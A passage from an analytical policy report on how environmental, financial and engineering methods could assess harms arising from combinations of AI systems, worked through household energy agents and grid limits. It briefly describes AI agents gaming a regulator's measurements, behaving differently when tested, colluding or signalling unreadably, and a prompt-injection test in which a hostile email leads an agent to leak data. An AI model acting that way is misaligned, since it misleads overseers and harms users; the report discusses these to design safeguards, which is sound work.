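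Only the military is likely to have access to all of that evidence, so it must hold the duty to investigate. It would be examining its own decisions, which is a strong reason to involve an outside investigator. Amodei's answer shows how little a developer may know about a deployment in which its model may have contributed to many deaths. A duty placed on the developer alone would fail here for the same reason as in Canada.

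### Proposed duties in US law

The main proposals in Congress nevertheless focus on developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the government could refuse permission, as New Jersey can for landfills.

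The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest in assigning responsibility. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could test how one company's models behave together, but they would need access to other companies' products to test most of the combinations described here. The liability rule might cover cases like the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. It would be harder to apply to the case of the open front door, because the assistant's maker intended it to read text messages aloud.

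## Do the environmental methods fit AI? The argument premise by premise

Rules aimed at single developers would leave many combination harms to somebody else. Environmental regulators have methods for harms with many contributors, but the case for borrowing them rests on four premises:

1. Some serious AI harms are combination harms.
2. Assessors who examine one model or system at a time cannot reliably find these harms.
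3. Environmental methods have found or limited comparable harms.
4. The conditions behind those successes hold for AI, or someone can create them.

If all four premises are true, environmental methods should inform AI assessment. That doesn't mean AI regulators should copy the whole procedure, because some parts may not fit and another field may have better methods.

### Are combination harms serious enough to matter?

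Very few areas have firm evidence. The German fuel station case provides good causal evidence, and engineers can show which part of an agent lets it leak data. Most of the other cases are demonstrations, simulations or single incidents. A sceptic could conclude that combination harms are a curiosity and that regulators should concentrate on chatbots that give bad medical advice.

However, the premise requires only some serious harms, and higher fuel margins can qualify because of their total cost. An extra cent of margin per litre costs drivers €100 million over ten billion litres. As some defenders of the premise point out, hardly anyone has looked for such harms elsewhere, which is a reason to look but not evidence that the harms exist.

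In finance, the concern is so far mostly about the future. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI agents at different institutions could speed up withdrawals and amplify market swings, even if each agent worked as intended. But the committee judged that firms still make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. In a survey published in October, 46 per cent of financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, while only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

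The premise is therefore true, but on present evidence it covers a handful of harms.

### Could better tests of single systems find them?

Companies already test more than the model alone. A security tester can give an agent its real tools, hide a hostile instruction in an email, and see whether the agent sends out private data. This test catches an enabling combination without using methods from environmental science. If every company tested its products in realistic settings, there might be few combination harms left to find.

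Such tests work when one company assembles all the parts, or when the tester knows which outside product to imitate. They can't detect correlated failure, however realistic they are, because a test of one hiring program can't show whether other programs reject the same people.

The law can also direct attention to the wrong unit. Hacker and colleagues sort systemic AI risks into four levels: one widely used model or platform, several models that fail together, models built into large platforms, and models built into institutions such as courts or banks. They object that the EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas finance research has long focused on interactions. A small model used across a whole industry could cause more harm than a powerful one with few users.

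So the second premise is strongest for correlated failures and for products from different companies, and weakest for agents that one company builds and tests with all their tools.

### What have environmental methods achieved?

The environmental methods have often failed. Canadian developers seldom found a significant cumulative effect, and American pollution budgets worked far better for factory pipes than for farm run-off. But laboratory experiments showed that chemicals can do harm together at doses that are harmless individually, and some limits on total pollution have worked.

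The US programme against acid rain is a good example. Sulphur dioxide from hundreds of power stations was acidifying lakes, and no single station was responsible. In 1990 Congress capped the stations' total emissions and had the EPA divide the cap into allowances that companies could trade. Emissions fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. Cheaper low-sulphur coal and later regulations explain part of the fall, but the cap also contributed. Monitors in the chimneys measured the gas continuously, a ton from one station counted the same as a ton from another, and the EPA had power over almost all the large sources.

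A critic can reply that this wasn't cumulative effects assessment, because Congress limited the total and so nobody had to predict what one more power station would do to a lake. This is a good reason to prefer limits on a total over project-by-project studies, but such limits are also part of the environmental tradition.

A more serious problem is that sulphur dioxide from different power stations simply adds up, and environmental regulators have much less experience of preventing harm from enabling combinations, such as the lock and the AI assistant. They can offer ways to look for such harm, but few examples of stopping it.

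### How AI differs from a pollutant

According to Nelson, rules on cumulative problems must provide four things: a clear idea of what to protect, information about its condition and the threats to it, interventions that keep harm within acceptable limits, and coordination among everyone involved. The differences between AI and pollutants mainly affect information. The thing to protect, such as a power grid, is the same whether a storm or an AI agent threatens it. If no regulator has power over the agents, legislators can give one that power, though they may not want to.

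**AI systems adapt and pursue aims.** Unlike a pesticide, an AI agent may change its behaviour because another agent is present or because a regulator is measuring it. For example, if an authority checked fuel margins every day at noon and fined stations with high ones, a pricing program that learns from its results might cut prices at noon and raise them afterwards. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

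The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes a further problem he calls asymmetric understanding. AI agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. If he is right, assessors will often fail to predict joint effects from what they know about each agent.

But environmental law has always regulated companies, which also adapt and pursue aims. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust of moving cars. An AI model may also behave differently if it detects a test, so assessors should also measure outcomes in the real market or grid. Adaptation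 makes laboratory predictions less reliable, but a limit on a measured outcome can still work if the measurement is hard to game.

**Versions change quickly.** A chemical stays the same after it is tested, but developers keep updating AI systems, so test results for them go out of date. Results for combinations go out of date faster. If each product independently has a one in four chance of changing in a given month, a test of one product has a 75 per cent chance of still being current a month later. For a pair, the chance is 0.75², or about 56 per cent, and after three months it is only 18 per cent. This makes any permanent catalogue of safe pairs impractical. Frequent updates affect a baseline or a limit much less, because these describe the thing to protect.

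**Attackers look for the worst combination.** Suppose there are a thousand home products, which form 499,500 pairs, and one pair in 10,000 lets a burglar in. A household with five products has ten pairs, so its chance of having a dangerous one is only about 0.1 per cent. But about 50 pairs are dangerous, and a burglar who discovers one can look for the homes that have it. Average risk is useful for pollutants that people meet by chance, but here it would badly understate the danger, as would a random sample of pairs.

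Pest control offers a small precedent, since people in that field search for harmful combinations on purpose. Manufacturers add piperonyl butoxide to some insecticides because it blocks enzymes that insects use to break the poison down. They found the combination by asking what protects the insect and how to disable that protection. AI assessors can search in a similar way by hiring people to attack a home or a company's systems with any products they choose.

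**There is no common dose.** Chemicals that act alike can be compared by potency, but AI systems share a unit only when they draw on the same resource. Without a common unit, regulators can't use a hazard index or divide a budget. The number of agents is a poor substitute. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of simulated trader. Herd-followers caused the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, while price manipulators caused the fewest but longest. Zheng concludes that rules should depend on behaviour instead of imposing uniform limits on volatility or turnover. The data come from a pilot on three cryptocurrencies, so they are better evidence of the difficulty than of the need for a particular rule.

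**AI's effects are often not tied to a place.** In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) proposed borrowing from the environmental justice movement, which fights the concentration of pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods. They recommended that auditors evaluate an algorithm's effects in a particular place. This works for a data centre's water use or police cameras in one district, but less well for trading agents, because two agents that affect each other may run on servers in different countries. Maps of pressures and New Jersey's rule on overburdened communities have the same limitation, since both depend on location.

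Assessors can often set boundaries by connections, such as a shared market or data store, instead of by distance. They may even be able to design the boundaries. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to form an economy closely connected to the human one unless people deliberately separate the two. Brunnermeier recommends separate markets that preserve a human fallback. This kind of separation is possible because people design markets for agents, whereas they can't redraw a river's catchment. However, a separated market is less useful to people who want their agents to deal with everyone.

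### What assessors can do with AI but not with rivers

AI systems are also easier to study than pollutants in some ways, because engineers can record every message an agent sends, copy the agent, and run it again under different conditions.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) shows what this makes possible. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told the company's model, Claude, what they liked to read. An agent then traded each person's book for them. Anthropic reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. The markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing.

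Reruns help greatly with two-by-two tests and with finding the cause of an accident. If logs show that the lock opened just after the assistant read out a message, an engineer can replay the message with and without the assistant.

But Anthropic was studying its own models in a market it had built. An outside assessor can copy another company's product only with permission or a legal right of access. Reruns are also less informative about slow changes in people, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because researchers can't return people to their earlier state and start again. A simulated market may also omit the product that causes the harm.

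### Cost and delay

Even methods that fit AI may take too long. CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the latest official count for the whole US government, covers 1,903 statements. For those finished in 2024, the median time from the formal announcement of a study to the final statement was 26 months. About 41 per cent took two years or less.

If a developer releases a model every three months, it will release eight more while officials study the first. Capabilities also change. In her June speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that by 2024 the length of the software tasks that the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 90 times longer in 26 months, so the finished statement would describe a model that few people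 still used.

The 26 months apply only to the most demanding kind of review, and CEQ estimates that about 99 per cent of reviews take shorter forms. The Transportation Department's environmental assessments took 9.6 months on average, though that is still long enough for about three AI releases. The 26 months also include time when work had stopped, for example because the applicant ran short of money or changed the project. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

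Officials can save time by studying a whole programme once and then writing shorter reviews of the projects within it. CATF's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), from an environmental group, finds that impact statements that build on an earlier review take less time than standard ones, though they are still rare for low-carbon energy. AI regulators could do the same by studying, say, all automated trading in a market, and then reviewing only what each new model changes.

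Many AI tests are also much quicker than fieldwork. At a dollar per run, the 21,100 runs that cover every pair of twenty systems would cost $21,100, and computers could do many of them at once. Companies might spend far longer negotiating access to one another's products than running the tests. Detecting slow harms, like the rise in German fuel margins, would still require a long test or a simulation.

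The delay objection is therefore decisive against a rule requiring a full cumulative study before every release. Such a rule would also harm people who would have benefited from the product in the meantime. The objection is much weaker against a sector-wide study that remains useful when models change, and it hardly applies to monitoring after release, which doesn't hold up the product.

### Stress tests in finance

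Financial regulators use system-wide stress tests to look for combined effects. In an ordinary stress test, a central bank describes a crisis and each bank calculates its losses. This can miss harm that arises because all the banks react at once, so a system-wide test includes their reactions.

In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock. It worked out what their responses would do to the market and then asked them again. Each firm's plan looked sensible by itself, but the plans could not all succeed because some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make.

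Central banks have begun to apply such methods to AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee decided to watch the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation that April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, writing that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios, adding them to its cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign partners to simulate herding among trading agents.

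The Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind, which the bank launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers will compare language models that manage investment portfolios with simpler programs that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike. That month, Breeden warned that agents could amplify market swings if they all respond the same way to similar prompts, as The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) reports.

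In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 test of operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test concerns cyberattacks and the disruption they cause. Work on herding among the firms' own agents is still at the simulation stage, so no results yet show that stress tests can find combination harms from AI.

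System-wide tests represent reactions better than most environmental assessments do, which makes them a good model for agents that respond to one another. But they depend on conditions much like those of the acid rain programme. The regulator has a list of firms, can demand answers from them, and can add up losses in money. No regulator has such a list for household assistants. Stress tests also focus on sudden shocks, so they would probably miss a slow rise in fuel margins.

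### Hazard analysis in engineering

Engineers often calculate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of the parts, such as the pumps that cool a nuclear plant. Wisakanto and colleagues modify this approach for AI because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because an AI system may discover ways of failing that its designers never listed. They compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

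A calculation from failure rates also misses accidents in which nothing breaks. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. Most likely, its sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the jolt as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as specified.

System-theoretic process analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant for such cases. Analysts start with the loss they want to prevent and draw a diagram of everything that can give or receive a command. For each command, they then ask what would happen if it came at the wrong time, came when nobody wanted it, or never came. For the front door, they would soon ask who or what can give the "unlock" command.

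This is probably the best available method for enabling combinations, and like environmental assessment it starts from what needs protection. But analysts need to know how the whole system fits together. NASA could get the drawings for both the lander's legs and its software, though nobody has a diagram of every device in a stranger's hall.

### Surveillance of drug interactions

Medicine has dealt with combinations that no manufacturer controls. The hay fever drug terfenadine went on sale in the United States in 1985. The liver normally converts it into a harmless substance, but the antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks the enzyme responsible. Terfenadine then builds up and can fatally disturb the heartbeat. Doctors published a case of this interaction in 1990. Terfenadine left the American market in 1998, after its manufacturer had introduced a safer replacement.

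Drug companies now look for such problems earlier without testing every pair of drugs. They check whether a new drug blocks or depends on any of a few enzymes and other proteins that many drugs share. AI assessors could similarly test a product against a few common routes, such as spoken commands, shared passwords and automatic payments. Unlike enzymes, the routes between AI products change as companies invent new ones.

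Regulators also collect reports of suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale. In 2011 Nicholas Tatonetti and colleagues searched the US reports and found signs that patients who took the antidepressant paroxetine with the cholesterol drug pravastatin had high blood sugar. Hospital records confirmed that blood sugar rose in patients on both drugs, but not in those on only one. Nobody had to foresee that these two drugs would interact, which is a major advantage over the environmental lists of foreseeable actions.

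The researchers could find the pattern because the reports and hospital records listed the other drugs each patient was taking, so using the method for AI would require incident reports that list the other technologies involved. Surveillance also detects a harmful combination only after it has hurt people, which makes it a poor defence against a rare but catastrophic one.

### Which methods fit

None of these fields has a complete method for AI. Stress tests are the most promising for agents that react to one another, hazard analysis for enabling combinations, and surveillance for pairs nobody thought of. Environmental regulation contributes the valued component, the fixed baseline and the limit on a total. It also offers long experience of what goes wrong when developers assess combined effects themselves.

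The fourth premise therefore holds for only some methods. The methods that depend least on knowing how each AI system behaves fit best. Those that need a common dose, a location or lasting test results fit only in special cases. This supports using environmental methods to inform AI assessment, but not adopting all of them.

| Environmental method | Condition it needs | Does AI meet the condition? |
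|---|---|---|
| Starting from a valued component | Agreement on something measurable to protect | Yes for grid stability and fuel margins; not yet for independent judgement |
| Fixed baseline | Records from before the technology spread | Often for markets and grids; rarely for effects on users' minds |
| Limit on the total, divided among contributors | A common unit and power over most contributors | Only for shared resources, such as a health service's phone lines, and only if a regulator has the power |
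| Hazard index | A common unit and a safe level | Only for shared resources; it cannot detect enabling combinations |
| Two-by-two interaction test | Ability to run each component alone and together | Yes, far better than for rivers, but assessors need access and results expire quickly |
| Map of pressures | Pressures that act in known places | Partly, for local markets and traffic; elsewhere connections must replace distance |
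| List of foreseeable other actions | Records of what is in use or planned | Mostly no, but a register could provide them |
| Cumulative assessment by the developer | Access to others' data and a reason to look for harm | Rarely, except when one company controls all the parts |
| Strategic assessment | A public body whose findings bind later decisions | Possible where strong regulators exist, as in finance; no such body for most consumer products |
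| Follow-up monitoring | Continuing measurements and power to require changes | Logs make measurement easier, but few regulators can see them across companies |

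## An adapted procedure, worked through household energy agents

Electricity supply meets more of the conditions for using environmental methods than most fields. Engineers can measure what needs protection, everyone can use power as a common unit, and regulators have authority over many of the companies. Household energy agents are therefore a favourable case for trying out an adapted procedure.

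These agents schedule a home's car charging and heating for the hours when electricity is cheapest. Some energy companies in Britain, the Netherlands and France already schedule their customers' car charging this way, and researchers are working on agents that manage more of the home. *EnergyBridge* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, evaluates what an agent achieves for the household, whether simulated users approve the same actions as real people, and how accurately the agent forecasts the demand it can shift. None of these tests covers the combined demand of several firms' agents.

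Suppose 100,000 homes in one region use agents from several firms, and each agent has to run a 3 kW device for one hour during the night. If all the agents choose the cheapest hour, they add 300 MW of demand at once, compared with 50 MW if they spread themselves evenly over six hours. These figures and those for the firms below are illustrative.

### Evidence that devices synchronise

In a December 2025 study, Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin described how AI agents could destabilise a power system. Their smart-grid scenario has agents in homes, in companies that pool the power of many homes, in national networks, and in trade between countries. One danger they describe is herding, in which trading bots read an optimistic forecast and buy electricity, other bots follow the rising trend, and news of the higher price attracts more buyers.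 They also consider tacit collusion, chaotic markets in which different kinds of agent keep reacting to one another, and signals that agents develop among themselves and that people cannot read.

The study sorts 17 risks into seven categories: communication, start-up, limit, exit, coalition-building, resource management and complexification. Herding is a "limit" risk, in which agents settle over time into a stable but harmful pattern. The risk closest to combination harm in general is "lack of system-level safety", a complexification risk in which safe components form an unsafe whole. An assessor could use the list to prompt ideas about possible risks.

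Darius and colleagues built their scenarios from earlier research rather than measurements, so the study describes how harm might arise but not how likely or how large it would be. Their account of herding concerns trading bots. They assumed that household agents respond to prices but did not test what happens when the agents do, and they left prevention to future work.

The evidence on electric cars is more direct. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how price-responsive charging affects local networks. Six used field experiments or meter data, and the rest were simulations. Almost all found that cars created a new peak in the cheap hours. In a randomised experiment with 202 drivers in Alberta in 2023, researchers offered some of the drivers 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to charge at home in off-peak hours. They then grouped the cars on paper, ten to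 a transformer, the device that lowers the voltage for a street. The reward alone led drivers to charge at the same time, so overloads in the off-peak hours rose by 133 per cent and total overloads more than doubled.

In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated heat pumps as well as cars on a rural German network. Thirty per cent of the connections had cars and 30 per cent had heat pumps. When each device minimised its own cost in a winter week, the load on the transformer reached 253 per cent of its rating. When the cars ignored prices and started charging at six in the evening, or on arrival if later, the load reached 138 per cent. The heat pumps were deliberately similar and powerful, which makes this a severe test.

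Hirth has a strong objection to most of these simulations, which is that 34 of the 38 he reviewed used prices fixed in advance, as Hein and colleagues also did. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, they raise its price until other hours are just as cheap. Hirth simulated 100 homes, half of which had a car that could charge and discharge according to price. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260 per cent, after he allowed for the growth in total consumption. When prices responded to demand, it rose by only 5 per cent.

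That result depends on cars being spread fairly evenly across the country, because a national price barely responds when many cars charge on one street. When Hirth cut the national fleet to a quarter but kept the same number of cars in the local network, the peak rose by 78 per cent even with responsive prices. His model also assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how all the agents will respond, though he reports anecdotal evidence that they do not yet do so. A retailer knows its own customers much better than its rivals'. The risk is therefore probably greatest in neighbourhoods with many cars and in markets where retailers misjudge the combined response, which gives little support for strict controls on every home in the country.

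### The steps and their origins

The procedure below combines steps from published proposals for AI with new applications of environmental practice. It is not a published method, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

| Step | Environmental practice it adapts | Origin of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A sector body names the valued component and the limit | Valued components and limits | New application |
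| 2. Firms register deployments above a certain size | Lists of other actions that affect the same component | New application; the EU's existing database covers only high-risk systems |
| 3. Assessors screen combinations for shared signals, models and resources, and for direct communication | Grouping pesticides by mechanism | Reid and colleagues describe most of these links; using them as a screen is new |
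| 4. Firms test the riskiest combinations together, first in simulation and then in a pilot | Experiments on chemical mixtures | Reid and colleagues propose joint testing in increasingly realistic settings |
| 5. The sector body keeps a margin for untested combinations | The margin of safety in pollution budgets | Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a buffer for unforeseen risks; taking it out of a shared limit is new |
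| 6. The sector body assigns shares of the limit or design duties | Pollution budgets and permit conditions | Reid and colleagues propose quotas and compulsory delays |
| 7. Monitoring triggers reassessment | Follow-up programmes | Gomez and colleagues propose pooled incidents and tolerances, and Šucha proposes automatic reviews; the trigger for a jump in adoption is new |

### Setting a limit and finding the firms

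The energy regulator is the natural sector body here. Suppose it finds that the regional network can carry 250 MW of price-responsive demand in any night hour. Firm A serves 50,000 homes that could draw 150 MW at once, Firm B serves 30,000 that could draw 90 MW, and Firm C serves 10,000 that could draw 30 MW. Another 10,000 households use agents from small firms or ones they built themselves. Each firm would pass an assessment of its own product, but all 100,000 homes together could draw 300 MW.

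Starting from the network guards against approving every developer's agent because its own contribution is tolerable, even though the combined load is not. But the regulator can still protect the wrong thing. A region may stay below 250 MW while one street with many electric cars overloads its transformer, and Hirth's results suggest that the street is the more likely problem. The regulator therefore also needs a limit for each transformer, and lower limits for very cold nights, when ordinary heating leaves less spare capacity.

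Next, the regulator has to find out which firms' agents are using the network. It could require any firm whose agents control more than 10 MW, about 3,300 homes in this example, to register. Each firm would state how much power its agents can move and how fast, which prices they follow, which model they use, and roughly where the homes are. Canadian developers often could not get other companies' plans, and a compulsory register would address that problem.

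A threshold based on firm size misses the combined effect of small firms that use the same software. If ten firms buy the same scheduling software and each controls 9 MW, none has to register, though the software could move 90 MW in the same minute. The regulator should also count the total controlled by each software supplier. That count will still miss agents that people build at home, so the regulator has to estimate those from meter readings.

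### Screening for links

With three large firms, the regulator could test every combination. With forty products there would be 780 pairs, so it would need to screen them. It could ask whether the agents in each pair follow the same signal, run on the same model, draw on the same resource, or communicate directly. Reid and colleagues describe how agents that react to a common signal can make the same decision at the same moment without agreeing to. Agents can also affect each other through a shared environment, for example when one fleet's charging raises the price another fleet pays.

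Firms A and B follow the same wholesale price. Firm C uses a fixed night tariff that starts at midnight, but its agent runs on the same model as Firm A's. All three have customers on the same transformers. The regulator should start with A and B, because they could move 240 MW in response to one price change. It should then add C and check what happens on nights when the cheapest hour begins at midnight.

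This step adapts the grouping of pesticides by mechanism and keeps the list of combinations short enough to test. Like that grouping, it can overlook a link between groups. For example, two firms may follow different prices but buy weather forecasts from the same company. When the forecast predicts a cold morning, both firms' heat pumps will start warming homes at four o'clock. Firms should therefore also register the outside data their agents depend on. The tests should include any system that can switch off a protection, such as the program that disconnects devices in an emergency.

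### Testing the agents together

The framework by Reid and colleagues, written for Australia's industry department in August 2026, describes how to test an assembled system. Failures may appear only after many rounds of interaction, so testers should run all the agents together in the configuration planned for real use. Testers begin in a controlled environment with few agents and few permitted actions, and add more as they gain confidence. They also introduce faults, such as a late reply or a corrupted message, and observe whether the system contains or amplifies them.

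When the agents belong to different organisations, no participant can inspect the others' agents or copy them into its own test. Reid and colleagues propose a shared test environment, compulsory joint tests, and results that all participants can see. Without such an environment, a firm can invent plausible rivals or use copies of its own agent, but the result will depend on its guesses. Firm A might find severe synchronisation among copies of its own agent and still learn nothing about how Firm B's agents respond.

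The regulator would run the two-by-two test on simulations of Firm A's and Firm B's agents. It might find that both fleets choose two o'clock, the price rises, and both move to three o'clock, where the price rises again. Reid and colleagues describe a similar cycle among shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier and drive up its price. The regulator could then delay the price feed to Firm A and see whether the swings grow.

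Reid and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of deciding where the system under test ends. In Hirth's electricity research, the peak rose by 260 per cent when the simulation excluded the wholesale market, but by 5 per cent when it included the market. A regulator that drew the boundary too narrowly could impose expensive controls on a problem that the market would mostly have solved.

The agents also adapt to one another, so a test may capture only an early stage of their behaviour. The number of possible situations grows steeply with the number of agents, and each situation must be tested many times. Testers simplify their tests to keep the work manageable, and Reid and colleagues warn that this leaves a wide gap between tests and real deployments. Researchers are still developing environments where independent organisations can enter agents with conflicting interests and run them together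 for long periods.

A pilot in real homes can narrow the gap. Suppose the regulator recruits 2,000 homes for one winter. If it scatters them across the region, hardly any street will have enough agents to strain its transformer. It would learn more about the strain on transformers by concentrating the homes on 20 of them, with 100 homes on each, to imitate a future in which nearly everyone has an agent. But the pilot would still shift only 6 MW of demand, too little to affect the wholesale price, so the regulator would depend on simulation to study the national market.

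Joint tests guard against the central weakness of single-product assessment, but they also let firms watch each other's agents for months, which may teach them how to avoid competing. The regulator could reduce this risk by running the tests itself and giving each firm only the results it needs to correct its own agents.

### Leaving a margin and dividing the rest

Even after these tests, the regulator will know little about combinations it did not try. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend "ample buffer" for unforeseen risks. Suppose the regulator sets aside 40 MW of the 250 MW, as American states keep a margin of safety when they divide a pollution budget.

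The size of the margin is partly a guess, but the regulator can compare it with the worst failure of a single firm. If Firm A's share of the limit is 100 MW and a faulty update makes all 50,000 of its homes charge at once, they will draw 150 MW. The extra 50 MW would exceed the margin. The regulator could enlarge the margin or make Firm A send each update to a tenth of its homes at a time, which would cut the possible excess to 5 MW. A margin can also disappear gradually if every new firm persuades the regulator to release a little of it.

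After the margin, 210 MW remains. The regulator reserves 30 MW for the small firms and home-built agents, and divides the other 180 MW among Firms A, B and C in proportion to their numbers of homes. Firm A gets 100 MW, B gets 60 and C gets 20, so each can run two-thirds of its homes in the same hour. Because the shares are in megawatts, they limit the total load even if the firms grow. If Firm A expands to 70,000 homes, it can run slightly less than half of them at once.

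The alternative is a design duty requiring every agent to pick a random start among the six cheapest hours. Average demand is then 50 MW, and nobody has to negotiate shares. The simulation by Hein and colleagues supports this approach. Giving each car its own random start time, centred on six in the evening, reduced the peak from 138 to 79 per cent of the transformer's rating, with the same trips and heat pumps.

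The maximum random delay has to suit what the regulator wants to protect. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to delay their response to a signal by a random time, normally up to ten minutes. This softens the sudden jump in demand that disturbs the grid's frequency. But if 100,000 cars each charge for an hour, all of them will still be charging at once for about 50 minutes, so a ten-minute spread does little to relieve an overloaded transformer.

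Random start times also work better for a region than for a street. Across 100,000 homes, chance variations almost cancel out. Among 20 homes on one transformer, an average of 3.3 would charge in each of the six hours, but there is about a 4 per cent chance of seven or more charging in any given hour. The agents must also choose their start times independently, because if a supplier's software gives every home the same "random" number, all the homes will start charging together.

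Spreading demand also has drawbacks. If the most expensive of the six hours costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour more than the cheapest, a household that charges in that hour pays 12 cents more that night. The power system also benefits less from cars absorbing surplus wind power. Hirth thinks his results weaken the case for such requirements, except where there are many more cars than the national average. It would be reasonable to start with the most crowded transformers and leave other homes free to follow the price.

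Changing the price is a less reliable remedy. Hein and colleagues added a German network fee that is lower between midnight and six in the morning. In 99 of 104 weeks, the highest peak occurred in the low-fee period, and it was still at least 90 per cent as high as before. A field experiment in Utrecht, which Hirth includes in his review, had more success with a charge that depended on how heavily loaded the transformer was. The operator also capped charging when prices were lowest, and the time the transformers spent congested fell by 21 per cent. The cap may explain why the cars did not create a later peak.

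The regulator has to enforce whichever rule it chooses. A firm that voluntarily spreads out its customers' charging will lose some of them to a rival that always charges in the cheapest hour, so Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail. Home-built agents, like farm run-off, are the hardest to control. Building the random delay into the charger would cover many of them too, though owners will sometimes need to override it and charge at once.

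### When to assess again

Smart meters and sensors on transformers can show whether demand stays within the limits. The regulator should also decide in advance which events will trigger a new assessment. Two such events are a change to the model or its instructions and a jump in adoption, such as a 25 per cent rise in the power that registered agents control. If that power grew by 10 per cent a month, it would trigger a reassessment about every ten weeks, so each one has to be quick. The regulator could rerun the saved simulation after each update and repeat the pilot only if the results changed materially.

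The regulator should also pool small incidents with a common cause, such as five transformers that overheat after the same software update. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents by technical cause, the AI capability involved, or context, with a different time window for each. They would also examine near misses. For example, a transformer that reaches 98 per cent of its limit on a mild night may well fail on a cold one.

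Gomez and colleagues found that a trigger threshold cannot work if it relies on information that nobody holds. An energy firm may not know that the developer of its language model changed it overnight, so the firm's contract with the developer should require notice. Firms could also avoid triggers by describing every update as minor. To check, the regulator could run a fixed set of price forecasts through each registered agent every week and see whether the agent's choices have changed.

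This step adapts the follow-up programmes that environmental assessors are supposed to run but often neglect. It is more likely to be carried out in electricity because the network operator needs the measurements anyway. The results also arrive much sooner than in Šucha's phased plan for effects on users.

Reassessment is too slow for an emergency, so the operator also needs a way to intervene automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest "circuit breakers" that first slow agents down and then pause them if the total keeps rising. But if the operator pauses 100,000 devices for an hour and releases them together, the 300 MW will return all at once. Hein and colleagues cite earlier research in which restricting heat pumps could worsen an overload because demand rebounds afterwards. The operator should release the devices in groups.

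### If a hostile user assembles the combination

So far, every firm has wanted to sell a working product and stay in business. Now suppose someone wants to cause a power cut. They combine a downloaded language model, a public search tool for internet-connected devices, and a list of stolen passwords to take over 20,000 chargers from different manufacturers. In 2018, Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University showed in simulations that an attacker who controlled enough high-powered home devices could disrupt a grid.

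The register fails because the attacker won't sign it. Dividing the limit into shares fails too, because the attacker has no permit to lose. The margin offers only weak protection. If 20,000 chargers that would otherwise be idle switch on together, they add 60 MW, more than the 40 MW the regulator set aside. The attacker can also wait for the coldest night, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

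The limits still apply in an attack, because a transformer overheats at the same load whoever causes it. Screening has to change, because the regulator can't list the attacker's tools. It can instead list the ways a charger accepts commands and ask which of them could reach thousands of chargers at once. Joint testing is still useful if the regulator hires people to attack the system with any public tools they like.

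An attacker who sends commands straight to the charger will bypass a random delay in the agent's software. If the charger enforces the delay instead, and nobody can turn it off remotely, the attacker's 60 MW will arrive gradually. Monitoring will detect the rise, but only automatic protection can respond in time.

For agents that deal with strangers on the open internet, Reid and colleagues advise firms to assume that any other party may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. A firm can restrict what its agents can do, so that a deceived agent causes little damage. An energy agent might be able to change a car's charging time within the owner's limits but not the charger's safety settings. Reid and colleagues also discuss agents with wider powers, which would rely on shared systems for checking identity and reputation, but consider most of those systems immature.

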